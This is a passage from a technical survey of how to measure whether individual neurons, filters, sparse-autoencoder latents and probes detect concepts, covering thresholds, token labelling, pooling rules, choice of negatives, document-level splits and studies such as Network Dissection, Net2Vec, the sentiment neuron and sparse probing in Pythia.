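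In many units, lower activations matched general concepts such as "building" or "sky", and higher ones matched particular objects. The lower activations also tended to surround the object that the higher ones marked. Some of this may come from enlarging the coarse activation grid, since interpolation puts intermediate values around every peak.

These results make it risky to lower a threshold to gain recall. The additional positives may be examples of a different concept rather than weaker examples of the same one, so precision has to be measured again at the new threshold. La Rosa and colleagues also examined a layer without ReLU in DenseNet-161. The range around zero was unspecialised for 95% of units, but the most negative range for only 5%, so strongly negative activations can also match specific concepts.

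### One filter or a weighted combination

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, asked how much a single channel, which they call a filter, loses compared with a weighted combination of all the filters in a layer. They used Broden's labels and AlexNet, with separate images for training and testing. For the task of marking a concept's pixels, they kept Network Dissection's 0.5% threshold and chose the filter with the highest IoU on the training images. The combination used the same thresholded filters, with weights that they trained for each concept:

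$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[A_k(x) > T_k\big]\Big)$$

Here $A_k(x)$ is filter $k$'s grid of activations, $T_k$ is its threshold, and the bracket is 1 where the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the combination marks the positions where that number exceeds ½. A single filter is the special case where one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

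In the first layer, the combination did at least as well as the best filter for 91.6% of the 682 concepts with masks. This share fell to 75.7% by the fifth layer. On a second task, deciding whether an image contains the concept anywhere, the share was between 85% and 90% in every layer. On average, combinations scored two to four times as high as single filters in networks trained with labels, and five to six times as high in networks trained without them.

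Fong and Vedaldi computed IoU only over images that contain the concept, so responding to cats in images without dogs did not lower a dog filter's score. The comparison therefore favours single filters that respond to several things. For the second task, they picked the filter with the largest weight in the full combination and retrained a classifier on that filter alone. Another filter might have been more accurate by itself, so these results may understate how accurate a single filter can be.

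The score over the whole dataset also hid many complete misses. For dogs and trains, the best filter had an IoU of zero on many images that contained the concept, often because no activation exceeded the threshold. Fong and Vedaldi therefore recommend showing examples from across the range of scores, not just the images with the highest activations.

Combinations rarely needed every filter in the layer. In the fifth layer, about 8 filters worked best for marking the pixels of parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still uses Network Dissection, the full Net2Vec combination and a 16-filter version as baselines for a newer method.

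Many filters also served several concepts. One fifth-layer filter responded to the bodies of sheep, horses and cows, and about 15% of the first-layer filters were the best choice for at least 20 concepts each in the pixel task. Some sharing was inevitable because there were more than ten concepts for every first-layer filter.

Single filters did best relative to the combination when labels were scarce. In the fifth layer, a single filter outperformed the combination on 133 concepts in the image-level task. Of these concepts, 103 had at most 20 positive training images, and all but one had fewer than 100. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the combination's worse results to overfitting, since a few dozen examples are too few to set hundreds of weights reliably but may be enough to pick out one good filter.

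## Which token positions count as positive

Network Dissection could compare a channel with a concept pixel by pixel because its dataset has masks for most concepts. In a language model, a unit has an activation at every token, but most text labels apply to a word, a phrase or a whole passage. A researcher therefore has to either convert these labels to token labels or combine the activations into one score for each labeled piece of text. This choice alone can change a unit's measured recall from 2.5% to 100%.

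### Five ways to label a token

Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 concepts and needed several labelling rules, because the concepts differ in how much text they cover. The common rules are:

- A property of the current token, such as containing a digit. The label depends on nothing else in the text.
- Every token of a span. For "subscript" in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas, Gurnee and colleagues counted all the tokens inside the braces as positive, but not the symbols that mark the subscript.
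- The last token of a span. For compound words such as "social security", they used only the activation on the second word.
- The token about to come. A position is positive if the next token has the property, which suits units that help to predict that token.
- The passage's label, copied to all its tokens. Every token of a French speech then counts as French, including names and numbers.

Suppose a researcher wants to detect mentions of diseases. Each positive passage has 200 tokens and contains five disease names of four tokens each. The unit is active only on the last token of each name, so it is active on 5 of the 200 tokens.

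| What counts as positive | Positives per passage | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token of the passage | 200 | 2.5% | 100% | 0.05 |
| Every token of a disease name | 20 | 25% | 100% | 0.40 |
| The last token of a disease name | 5 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| A token just before any token of a name | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The passage, if any token is active | 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

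The recall of 2.5% is correct, but it doesn't measure how well the unit finds passages that mention a disease. Copied labels are suitable for testing whether a unit is active throughout a kind of text, such as French or legal prose. Ranking units by their scores on copied labels will favour such units over those that respond to a few decisive words.

The fourth row has the same 20 labels as the second, each moved one token earlier, yet F1 falls from 0.40 to 0. On ordinary text, it can be hard to tell which of the two rules fits a unit. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "Eiffel Tower", which their models split into "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower". A neuron that is active on "iff" could be recognising the start of the name or helping to produce the rest of it, and its activations would be the same in either case. Texts in which the same fragment continues in different ways can distinguish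 these explanations. For compound words, the researchers kept only pairs in which neither word made the other more than 30% likely, so that the second word would not be easy to predict from the first.

### What the text so far can determine

Most language models work from left to right, so an activation depends only on the current token and those before it. If a German passage opens with "Die", nothing at that point distinguishes the German article from the English verb. If the passage's label is copied to every token, "Die" still counts as German, and a unit that is inactive there is scored as a miss even though no unit could reliably identify the language that early.

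These early misses make recall depend on passage length. A unit that is inactive on the first ten tokens of every German passage and active on all later ones has a recall of 95% on passages of 200 tokens, but 50% on passages of 20. Plotting recall against position shows whether the misses are at the beginning. If they are, the researcher can leave out the first few tokens of every passage, including the negatives, as long as the rule is fixed before the final test.

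The opposite problem occurs at the end of a span, where a unit can remain active after the concept has ended. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that was active on all passive verbs and on neighbouring prepositions. Counting false positives separately for tokens next to a span shows how many of a unit's errors are of this kind.

A useful activation can also fall on a token that by itself carries no information about the label. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (Haque, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) studied models that process an antibody as a sequence of amino acids. One of its concepts was which gene a segment near the end of the antibody's heavy chain came from. For the most common of these genes, two of the three best latents were mostly active on amino acids that are the same in all the human genes of this family. The current token could not identify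 the gene, so the information must have come from the amino acids before it.

Words that the model splits into pieces need similar care. Gurnee and colleagues note that "Harvard" is one token after a space but becomes "Har" and "vard" without one. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how models put such pieces back together. In layer 1 of Llama-2-7B, attention carries information from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece's own vector. Across twelve models, the process took 1 to 5 layers in those that encode positions by rotating vectors, as Llama does, and 5 to 10 in those that learn a separate vector for each position.

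A word's last piece is therefore usually a better position to label than its first, and a unit in a very early layer may miss split words that a later unit detects. In the Pythia models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, first-layer neurons depend only on the current token, so none can respond to a compound word as a whole. Using a later layer does not always help. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that the last piece's vector can usually be decoded as the whole word after 3 to 5 layers, but that its method never recovered the word for 23% of split words. Computing recall separately for whole and split words shows whether tokenisation is causing a unit's misses.

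Many models also add a special token at the start of the text. In a left-to-right model nothing precedes this token, so a unit has the same activation on it for every passage. If that activation is higher than the unit's activation on any other token, taking the maximum over each passage gives every passage the same score. The researcher should leave out the start token, along with the padding tokens that bring short passages up to a fixed length.

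### Which tokens serve as negatives

Random tokens are the obvious choice for negatives, and only they can give a false positive rate for ordinary text. But they rarely include cases near the boundary of a concept, as with the supposed "politician" neuron. Gurnee and colleagues therefore used only other verbs as negatives for verb tenses. For numerators in formulas, they took half of the negatives from denominators. For "social security", they used pairs that shared one of the two words.

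Random negatives can miss other kinds of token that activate a neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for "title of a scientific paper", but when they counted its activations over whole papers, fewer than half were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which are a small part of a paper and so rarely appear among random tokens. The labelled sample also had a far higher proportion of title tokens than a paper does, since positives made up about a quarter of the LaTeX datasets on average, and this raised precision further.

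The effect on AUROC can be just as large. Suppose that 10% of tokens belong to names or dates, that half of these are false, and that a unit is equally active on every name and date and inactive elsewhere. If all other tokens count as negatives, the unit has 100% recall for false names and dates, a 5.3% false positive rate and an AUROC of 0.97. If only true names and dates count as negatives, its AUROC is 0.50. Reporting results separately for the two sets of negatives shows both how often a detector would raise false alarms and whether it responds to the intended concept.

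### Token labels for false names and dates

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset that makes this comparison possible. Language models wrote long answers to questions about science, famous people, court cases and other topics. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out entities, such as names, dates and citations, and searched the web for evidence. An entity counts as hallucinated if the search did not support it or found too little information. Its label applies to all its tokens, and all tokens outside entities are negatives. An earlier dataset, HalluEntity, has labels of this kind for 157 biographies.

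Copying an entity's label to all its tokens can still mislabel some of them. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last token, "02", is wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore trained their probes with two penalties. One compares every token's score with its copied label, and the other compares only the highest score in each entity with the entity's label. Training gradually shifts from the first penalty to the second, so the probe can learn to give one decisive token a high score and the rest low scores. In testing, each entity's score is also the highest score among its tokens. A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B scored this way had an AUROC of 0.87 and detected 65% of hallucinated entities at a false positive rate of 10%.

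That rate covers only the entities that Claude picked out. A monitor that runs on every token can also raise false alarms on the text between them, which this test doesn't measure. Those false alarms matter in practice because Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping a model's answer as soon as any token exceeded a threshold.

The labels contain errors. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. In a second test, the researchers put 904 known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling procedure found 80.6% of these and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If these rates applied to the main test set and the mistakes were random, even a perfect detector could not have an AUROC above about 0.82 against such labels. The probe's AUROC is 0.87, so either the labels are more accurate on the models' own answers or the probe has learned some of the labeller's mistakes.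 Hand-checking a few hundred entities would help to show which. This is worth doing because others have started to train on the same labels, as in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025).

### From token activations to a passage score

When only the passage has a label, the alternative to copying it is pooling. For a passage of $n$ tokens with activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the three usual rules are

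$$s_{\text{last}} = h_n, \qquad s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad s_{\text{max}} = \max_i h_i$$

The last token is a natural choice for a left-to-right model because only its activation can depend on the whole passage. But the unit may respond to a word in the middle and be inactive again by the end. The mean uses the activations at every token, while the maximum keeps only the largest.

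The best rule depends on how the concept affects the activations. In this example, passages have 200 tokens whose activations are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in negative passages. In one kind of positive passage, five tokens have a mean activation of 4, like the disease names. In the other, all 200 tokens have a mean activation of 0.5, as might happen with a writing style. The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind of positive passage from a negative one.

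| Positive passages | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong response on 5 tokens | 0.51 | 0.84 | over 0.99 |
| Weak response on all 200 tokens | 0.64 | over 0.99 | 0.82 |

The mean also hides which tokens raised it. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a neuron for French nouns and one for French verbs could both look like a neuron for French after averaging. They therefore looked at individual tokens to check the French neuron their search had found.

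Both the mean and the maximum can change with passage length. If the same five disease names appear in 2,000 tokens instead of 200, their contribution to the mean is a tenth as large, and a threshold that suits short passages will miss long ones. Haque and colleagues describe a mean that leaves out zeros, which avoids this problem for a sparse latent. But it gives a passage with one accidental activation the same score as a passage with fifty real ones of equal strength.

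The maximum has the opposite problem, because a longer passage has more chances to include a false alarm. If each token in a negative passage of $n$ tokens independently exceeds the threshold with probability $f$, the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-f)^n$.

| Tokens in the passage | Negative passages flagged at a token rate of 0.1% | Token rate that flags 1% of passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
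| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0001% |

If false alarms on different tokens were independent, a false positive rate of 0.1% per token would flag most negative passages of 1,000 tokens. In real text they are not independent, which usually lowers the share of passages flagged. If false alarms come in bursts of ten, for example, the same token rate gives one burst per 10,000 tokens and flags about 10% of the passages. The size of the bursts is rarely known in advance, so it is better to compute the maximum score in each of many negative passages, of the length expected in use, and set the threshold from those maxima.

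A difference in passage length can also make an uninformative unit appear to separate the classes. Suppose positive passages have $n_1$ tokens, negative passages have $n_0$, and the unit's activations are random and never tie. The largest of the $n_1 + n_0$ activations in a positive-negative pair is equally likely to occur at any token, so the AUROC of the maximum is $n_1/(n_1+n_0)$. With 400 and 100 tokens, this is 0.80. Researchers can avoid this by matching the lengths of positives and negatives or by cutting all passages into windows of equal size.

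Obeso and colleagues' test of mathematical reasoning may include some of this effect. Solutions to mathematics problems have no entities, so they scored each solution by its highest token score. The linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.86, but length alone would account for part of that figure if wrong solutions tend to be longer than correct ones.

### A benchmark of pooling rules

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts in three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most passages had 300 to 500 tokens, and each concept had about 700 positive and 700 negative passages for the main test. Each rule reduced a passage to one vector. A linear probe then classified the vectors and was scored by five-fold cross-validation. The table gives the AUROC for some of the rules, averaged over concepts and models.

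| Pooling rule | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean of the means of four equal parts ("hierarchical") | 0.780 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.770 |
| Mean of the last piece of each word | 0.769 |
| One token chosen at random | 0.765 |
| Last token | 0.764 |
| Maximum of each vector entry | 0.748 |
| First token | 0.502 |

The first token performs at chance, as expected if it is a start token with nothing before it. The other rules differ little. A random token does about as well as the last one and nearly as well as the mean, which suggests that for many concepts the relevant information is available at most positions. Six of the concepts, including academic tone and bureaucratic language, had AUROCs above 0.90 with nearly every sensible rule. On the six concepts of medium difficulty, the hierarchical rule beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11.

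There is reason to doubt that the hierarchical rule, which Agarwal presents as the winner, is better than the plain mean. The two are identical if the number of tokens is a multiple of four. Otherwise the last part is up to three tokens shorter than the others, which changes the weight of a token by about 4% at most in a passage of 300 or more tokens. A gain of 0.010 would have to come mainly from the two concepts with shorter passages, toxicity and deference, or from a difference between the program and the definition. Such differences seem to exist, since two rules in the benchmark that both take the first token by definition scored 0.50 and 0.66.

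The benchmark's results provide little evidence about how to pool a single unit's activations. For a linear score, averaging the vectors before scoring gives the same result as averaging the token scores. But the benchmark's maximum pooling takes the highest value of each vector entry separately, so it may combine values from hundreds of tokens into a vector that no token had. Taking the maximum of one unit's activations involves no such mixture. Most of the passages are also of similar length, so the benchmark can't show how maximum pooling behaves when lengths differ. The pooling rule chosen for the baseline matters too, and the use of maximum-pooled baselines to compare latents with linear probes is disputed.

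### Precision per residue, recall per domain

A third option, used in protein research, is to count in different units for precision and recall. Protein language models treat each amino acid, or residue, as a token. Biologists have labelled many stretches of protein sequences as domains, which are parts of a protein with a known structure or function. A domain can have hundreds of residues, while a latent may respond to only one or two of them.

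Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a protein model from Meta, and compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. One latent was active on two positions in the domains of an enzyme called tyrosine recombinase. On the 45 such domains in their test set it had perfect precision, but its recall over residues was 0.011. They therefore changed the definition of recall:

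$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correctly flagged residues}}{\text{flagged residues}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains with a correctly flagged residue}}{\text{all domains}}$$

Recall for this latent rises to 1.0, and F1, the usual combination of precision and recall, rises from 0.02 to 1.0. The adjusted score shows that the latent finds every one of these domains, but not whether it marks each domain in full, because a latent active on all of a domain's residues would also score 1.0.

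Mixing the two ways of counting can hide errors. Suppose a latent is active on 200 residues in each of ten correct domains and on a single residue in each of 200 unrelated proteins. Its precision is 2,000/2,200, or 91%, and its F1 is 0.95, although 200 of the 210 proteins it flags are wrong, which gives a per-protein precision of 5%. Counting each run of neighbouring active residues as one detection, and reporting precision over both detections and residues, would reveal these errors.

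At least the adjustment does not raise an uninformative latent's F1 above the usual baseline of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of all residues that lie in the domains. With domains of 200 residues, a latent that is active at random on 1% of residues hits 87% of the domains, but its precision is only $\pi$.

To choose a threshold, Simon and Zou scaled each latent so that its maximum over 50,000 proteins was 1, and tried 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. They selected latents on 25,000 proteins and tested them on another 25,000. In the best layer, 2,548 latents had an F1 above 0.5 for some concept in both halves, compared with at most 46 neurons in any layer. Narrow units gain most from the adjusted recall, so part of this gap is due to how recall is defined. Some apparent false positives were due to missing labels. One latent was active on a protein with no label for a motif called the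 Nudix box, but a second database listed the motif there.

Haque and colleagues adapted this procedure to antibodies, with thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. For the genes, they averaged each latent over the whole sequence, so every antibody had one score and one label, and recall needed no adjustment. They counted a latent as a match only if its F1 exceeded the F1 baseline by at least 0.2. The prevalences in the table follow from the baselines.

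| Gene | Prevalence | Baseline F1 | F1 required | Best latent's F1 | Latents that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGHJ1 | 2% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 1 |
| IGHJ2 | 11% | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 6 |
| IGHJ3 | 9% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 17 |
| IGHJ4 | 35% | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 1 |
| IGHJ5 | 25% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0 |
| IGHJ6 | 19% | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 16 |

The best latent for IGHJ5 scores 0.49, only 0.09 above what always answering "yes" would give. Without the baseline, it would seem better than the best latent for IGHJ1, which scores 0.37. The fixed margin is flawed, however, because it becomes harder to meet as a concept becomes more common. When a concept covers more than two thirds of the examples, the baseline is above 0.8 and even a perfect latent cannot pass. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that the margin is somewhat arbitrary.

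### Splitting and resampling by document

Tokens from the same document are not independent, which affects how the data should be split as well as the sample size. If a researcher assigns tokens to the selection and test sets at random, most documents will contribute to both. The researcher could then mistake a neuron that responds to fishing quotas for a French neuron because one long French debate about fishing appears in both sets. Putting each document entirely in one set prevents this.

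A standard formula gives the effect on the sample size. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors on two tokens of the same document, and each document contributes $m$ tokens, then $N$ tokens are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose that a test set has 100 negative documents of 1,000 tokens each, and that the correlation is 0.05. The 100,000 tokens are then worth about 2,000. If the measured false positive rate is 0.1%, treating the tokens as independent gives a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, but the correct figure is about 0.07, and the data can't rule out a rate twice as high.

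The researcher can get a suitable interval without knowing $\rho$ by using the bootstrap, a standard resampling method, on whole documents. Each repetition draws as many documents as the test set contains, with replacement, keeps all their tokens and recomputes the metric. After a thousand or more repetitions, the interval is the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. This works poorly when there are few documents. If all the positive tokens come from three documents, more tokens from the same three will not make the estimate of recall reliable, so a report should also give the number of documents that contain positives.

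Sometimes the right group is larger than a document. Gurnee and colleagues took one stretch of text from each document in their language dataset, so its 14 million tokens gave 28,084 separate examples. But all came from the European Parliament, and the researchers warn that a probe might have learned a style or topic instead of a language. Only a test on text from another source can rule that out. For facts about people, they limited each name to three appearances, which reduces the influence of any one person. Keeping all the texts about a person in the same set would also prevent a neuron that detects that person from passing the test.

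Proteins raise the same issue because many are closely related and have similar sequences. Simon and Zou divided their proteins at random, so related proteins could fall in both halves. Haque and colleagues first grouped antibodies whose binding regions were at least 80% similar and then kept each group in a single set, which is a stricter test of whether a latent generalises.

Pairs of nearly identical texts need the most care. For seven concepts, Agarwal made the negatives by rewriting positive passages, for instance by removing words such as "because". Four of these concepts had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.41. Agarwal describes these as near chance, but with 700 passages in each class, chance variation in one AUROC is only about 0.015. Results this far below 0.5 suggest that one version of a passage was sometimes in the training set and the other in the test set. A probe trained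 on the positive version tends to give the negative version a high score too. Keeping both versions in the same set would test this explanation.

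## Studies of single neurons in language models

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) ran the best-known early test of a single unit in a language model in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They classified film reviews as positive or negative, reading the unit only once per review, at the end of the text, which avoided the problem of choosing token positions.

### The sentiment neuron

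Their model was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. It reads text one step at a time and stores what it retains in a single vector. They trained it for about a month to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without any sentiment labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the vector's 4,096 numbers, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. One unit stood out when they inspected the weights. On reviews from the film site IMDB, its final activations formed two clearly separated peaks, one for each sentiment label, and a threshold on this unit classified the reviews nearly as well as the whole vector did.

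| Classifier | Accuracy on IMDB reviews |
|---|---|
| Earlier classifier on short word sequences | 91.87% |
| One unit with a threshold | 92.30% |
| All 4,096 units | 92.88% |
| Best earlier system | 94.09% |

The test set has 25,000 reviews, so the unit made about 1,925 errors and the full vector about 1,780. These figures support the claim that the other 4,095 units add little to a linear classifier that already has this one. That is narrower than Radford and colleagues' suggestion that almost all the sentiment information in the model is in this one number, because many of the other units could carry weaker copies of the same information without changing the full vector's accuracy of 92.88%. Removing the unit and retraining the classifier on the rest would test whether they do. Donnelly and Roegiest analysed the unit again in *On interpretability and feature representations* (2019), which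 Gurnee and colleagues cite among works on the limits of probing.

Half of the test reviews are positive, and the accuracy depends on that balance. If the unit misclassifies positive and negative reviews at the same rate, then in a collection where only 10% of reviews are negative, 43% of the reviews it classifies as negative would be positive.

Reading the unit at the end of the text can also give the wrong label, because the unit follows the sentiment of the passage the network is currently reading. A long complaint with a friendly last line could count as positive. Radford and colleagues suspect that their model concentrates on the last few sentences, because it did relatively worse on whole documents than on single sentences. The model was also less impressive outside product and film reviews. On Yelp's reviews of businesses, the full vector reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of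 a linear classifier on common word sequences. A threshold on one unit is a special case of a linear classifier on the full vector, so the sentiment neuron alone should reach roughly 95.22% at most.

### Ranking every neuron in a network

Radford and colleagues came across their neuron while looking at a classifier's weights. Later studies score every neuron in a transformer for a chosen concept, so the neurons they find depend on the scoring rule.

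Suau and colleagues developed a search for "expert" neurons so that they could steer what a model writes by changing those neurons' activations. The search treats each neuron as a classifier on its own and ranks neurons by average precision. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) used the same search in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, later retitled *ExpertLens*, to study how models represent everyday concepts such as "cat". For each concept, they used 400 sentences that contain it and 1,000 about other concepts, all written by a language model. They counted a neuron as an expert if its average precision exceeded a cut-off, which they varied from 0.5 to 0.9.

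They treat 0.5 as the line between neurons with a positive and a negative association with the concept. That line is right for AUROC, but the baseline for average precision is the prevalence, here 400/1,400, or 0.29. A neuron with an average precision of 0.4 is therefore positively associated with the concept, and even one that ranks every positive sentence last scores 0.16.

An expert near the 0.5 cut-off can also be a poor detector in ordinary text. For example, an on-off neuron with 50% recall and a false positive rate of 8% has an average precision of exactly 0.50 and a precision of 71% on these 1,400 sentences. If only 1% of sentences contained the concept, its average precision would drop to 0.03 and its precision to 6%.

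Fedzechkina and colleagues repeated the search on eight random samples of sentences, and the sets of experts had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.8, so the selection depends little on which sentences are sampled. But a neuron that responds to the word "cat" and not to cats in general would be selected just as reliably. Doubling the number of negatives made the sets less stable at high cut-offs, perhaps because some sentences about dogs also mention cats and are therefore mislabelled.

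Their main result is that the overlap between two concepts' expert sets tracks how similar people judge the concepts to be. Across 1,000 word pairs, the rank correlation between overlap and human ratings was 0.79 in the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters. The correlation between human raters was 0.84, while similarities computed from the model's vectors for single words reached at most 0.25. The lowest cut-off for counting a neuron as an expert, 0.5, gave the best match with the human ratings. A large set of mediocre neurons can therefore reflect a concept's meaning well, even if no single neuron in the set would make a usable detector.

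Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, ranked neurons by accuracy instead. They used RoBERTa, an older model that reads text in both directions, and a method called prompt tuning. This places a few trainable vectors, the soft prompt, in front of the text and adjusts only those vectors until the model gives the right labels. For a task with two labels, the search has five steps:

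1. Train a soft prompt for the task.
2. For each neuron and each position in the prompt, compute the mean activation over the training examples and use it as the threshold.
3. On separate examples, predict "positive" when the activation is above the threshold, and compute the accuracy $A$.
4. Score the neuron as $\max(A, 1-A)$.
5. Keep the score at the best prompt position, and average it over five separately trained prompts.

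The fourth step accounts for neurons whose low activations indicate the positive class, which Wang and colleagues compare to inhibitory neurons in the brain. If a neuron's activation is below its mean on 90% of positive sentences and above it on 90% of negative ones, its accuracy is 10%, and reversing its predictions raises that to 90%. Ranking by average precision would put this neuron near the bottom. Neither method would find a neuron whose activations on positive examples lie at both ends of its range.

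The best neuron reached 91.6% on one task, where the whole prompt-tuned model reached 91.8%, and 92.0% on another, where the model reached 91.6%. On a third task, skill neurons reached only 56.0%, compared with 70.0% for the model. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier on several neurons for tasks with more than two labels, so only the two-label results are for single neurons.

Using the same examples to choose the best of many neurons and to measure its accuracy raises these scores, but not by enough to explain 92%. RoBERTa-base has about 37,000 feed-forward neurons, and if all of them predicted at random, the best would be right on about 57% of 1,000 balanced examples.

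More importantly, the prompt was already trained on the labels. When Wang and colleagues instead used the average or maximum activation over the sentence's own tokens, they found hardly any neurons with high accuracy. Because RoBERTa processes text in both directions, a neuron's activation at a prompt position can depend on the whole sentence, and tuning the prompt may direct the relevant information there. Neurons still predicted labels much better than chance with random and hand-written prompts, but the 92% accuracy was obtained with a tuned prompt, so it is not the accuracy of a neuron in an untouched network.

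The score is also unreliable for rare concepts because it is an accuracy. Suppose 10% of examples are positive and a neuron's activation is unrelated to the label. If the neuron exceeds its mean on only 1% of examples, as a neuron with rare, strong activations might, it will score 89%. A useful neuron with 85% recall and a 15% false positive rate would score lower, at 85%.

### One-neuron probes for many concepts

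Gurnee and colleagues ran the broadest of these searches in 2023, in seven Pythia models. The smallest has 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons. They tested more than 100 concepts, including natural and programming languages, parts of speech, compound words, features of LaTeX documents and facts about people. For each concept and layer, they kept the neurons whose mean activation differed most between positive and negative examples. They then searched among those for the best single neuron or small set and scored the resulting probe by F1.

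The first filter favours neurons with large activations. A neuron with small activations can separate the classes cleanly and still have a small difference in means, so the filter may discard it before anyone computes its F1.

Gurnee and colleagues chose F1 because they cared most about the positive class. The Matthews correlation coefficient gave largely the same results. The share of positives differs between the groups of concepts, so the F1 scores do not all have the same baseline.

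| Concepts | Average share of positives | F1 of always answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Natural languages, programming languages, sources of text | 11% | 0.20 |
| Occupations | 17% | 0.29 |
| Grammar, compound words, kinds of athlete | 20% | 0.33 |
| LaTeX features, plain-text features | 26% | 0.41 |
| Gender, being alive, US political party | 50% | 0.67 |

An F1 of 0.7 would therefore be a strong result for "French" but would show almost nothing for "female". Comparisons between models avoid this problem because every model was run on the same examples. Larger models had better single neurons for programming languages and facts about people, while scores for parts of speech and compound words changed little with model size.

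Some of the gain with size may be an artefact, because Gurnee and colleagues report each model's best held-out F1 over all layers, and the largest model has 32 layers while the smallest has six. Other concepts can become harder to find in a single neuron as models grow. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet. A one-neuron probe for "all capitals" would then have lower recall in the larger model, even though that model makes finer distinctions.

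The search also failed for some concepts. Gurnee and colleagues had hoped to find a neuron for false statements, but probes with few neurons did poorly. Accuracy rose until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90%. They think even this probe may have picked up a reaction to unexpected words rather than falsehood.

These models are small and old by current standards, and their feed-forward layers are dense, so every neuron processes every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which divide a feed-forward layer into blocks called experts (unrelated to the expert neurons above). A router sends each token to only a few blocks. *The Expert Strikes Back*, a 2026 conference paper, compares the two designs using the same kind of sparse probe. Neurons inside the blocks were consistently less polysemantic than those in dense layers, and the gap widened when the router used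 a smaller share of the blocks. This is encouraging for reading single neurons, but the router also limits recall. A neuron has no activation on tokens the router doesn't send to its block, so if only 60% of French tokens reach that block, the neuron's recall for French can't exceed 60%.

### Near-perfect scores on a narrow test

Gurnee and colleagues studied 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each compound, they collected 2,000 short texts that end with it. As negatives, they used 4,000 texts that end with its first word followed by something else, and 4,000 that end with its second word preceded by something else. Many individual neurons separated the positives from the negatives almost perfectly.

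In ordinary text, the same neurons were active on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", to "International Coven" and, over 300 million tokens, to many other phrases. In a larger sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 highest activations were on a fragment of German words that begin with "Schönhe". Looking only at these top examples would have suggested that the neuron detects a piece of German spelling, rather than the mathematical term suggested by the labelled test.

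The score is misleading partly because of the negatives and partly because of the prevalence of positives. If a neuron is active on 99% of the positive texts and 1% of the negatives, and 20% of the texts are positive, its precision is 96% and its F1 is 0.98. If instead the compound ends at one token in 100,000, as it might in ordinary text, and the neuron is active on one token in 1,000 overall, its recall is still 99% but its precision is about 1%.

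Summing the activations of a few neurons can distinguish a phrase more reliably than using one neuron that also responds to other phrases. For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues summed the activations of three neurons in one layer, and the total separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Each neuron responds to many other phrases, but these mostly differ from neuron to neuron. If each neuron were active on one unrelated token in 1,000, independently of the others, all three would be active on only one in a billion. Real neurons are not independent, but their overlap can still be small enough for the sum to distinguish the phrase.

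Many neurons also passed the test. In one comparison, one to five neurons usually stood out, but the best 50 in a layer all had high F1 scores. Random mixtures of neurons scored lower, which suggests that individual neurons have some special role. However, because so many neurons had similar scores, a high rank is weak evidence that a particular neuron is the one for "social security".

### Why low precision and low recall are only clues

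Low precision can mean that a neuron responds to a broader concept than its label describes, or to several unrelated concepts. The paper-title neuron was also active on section titles, so "title" describes it better than "paper title". The compound-word neurons had low precision in ordinary text because they responded to unrelated strings, such as "prime factors" and "Schönhe". Distinguishing these cases requires reading the false positives.

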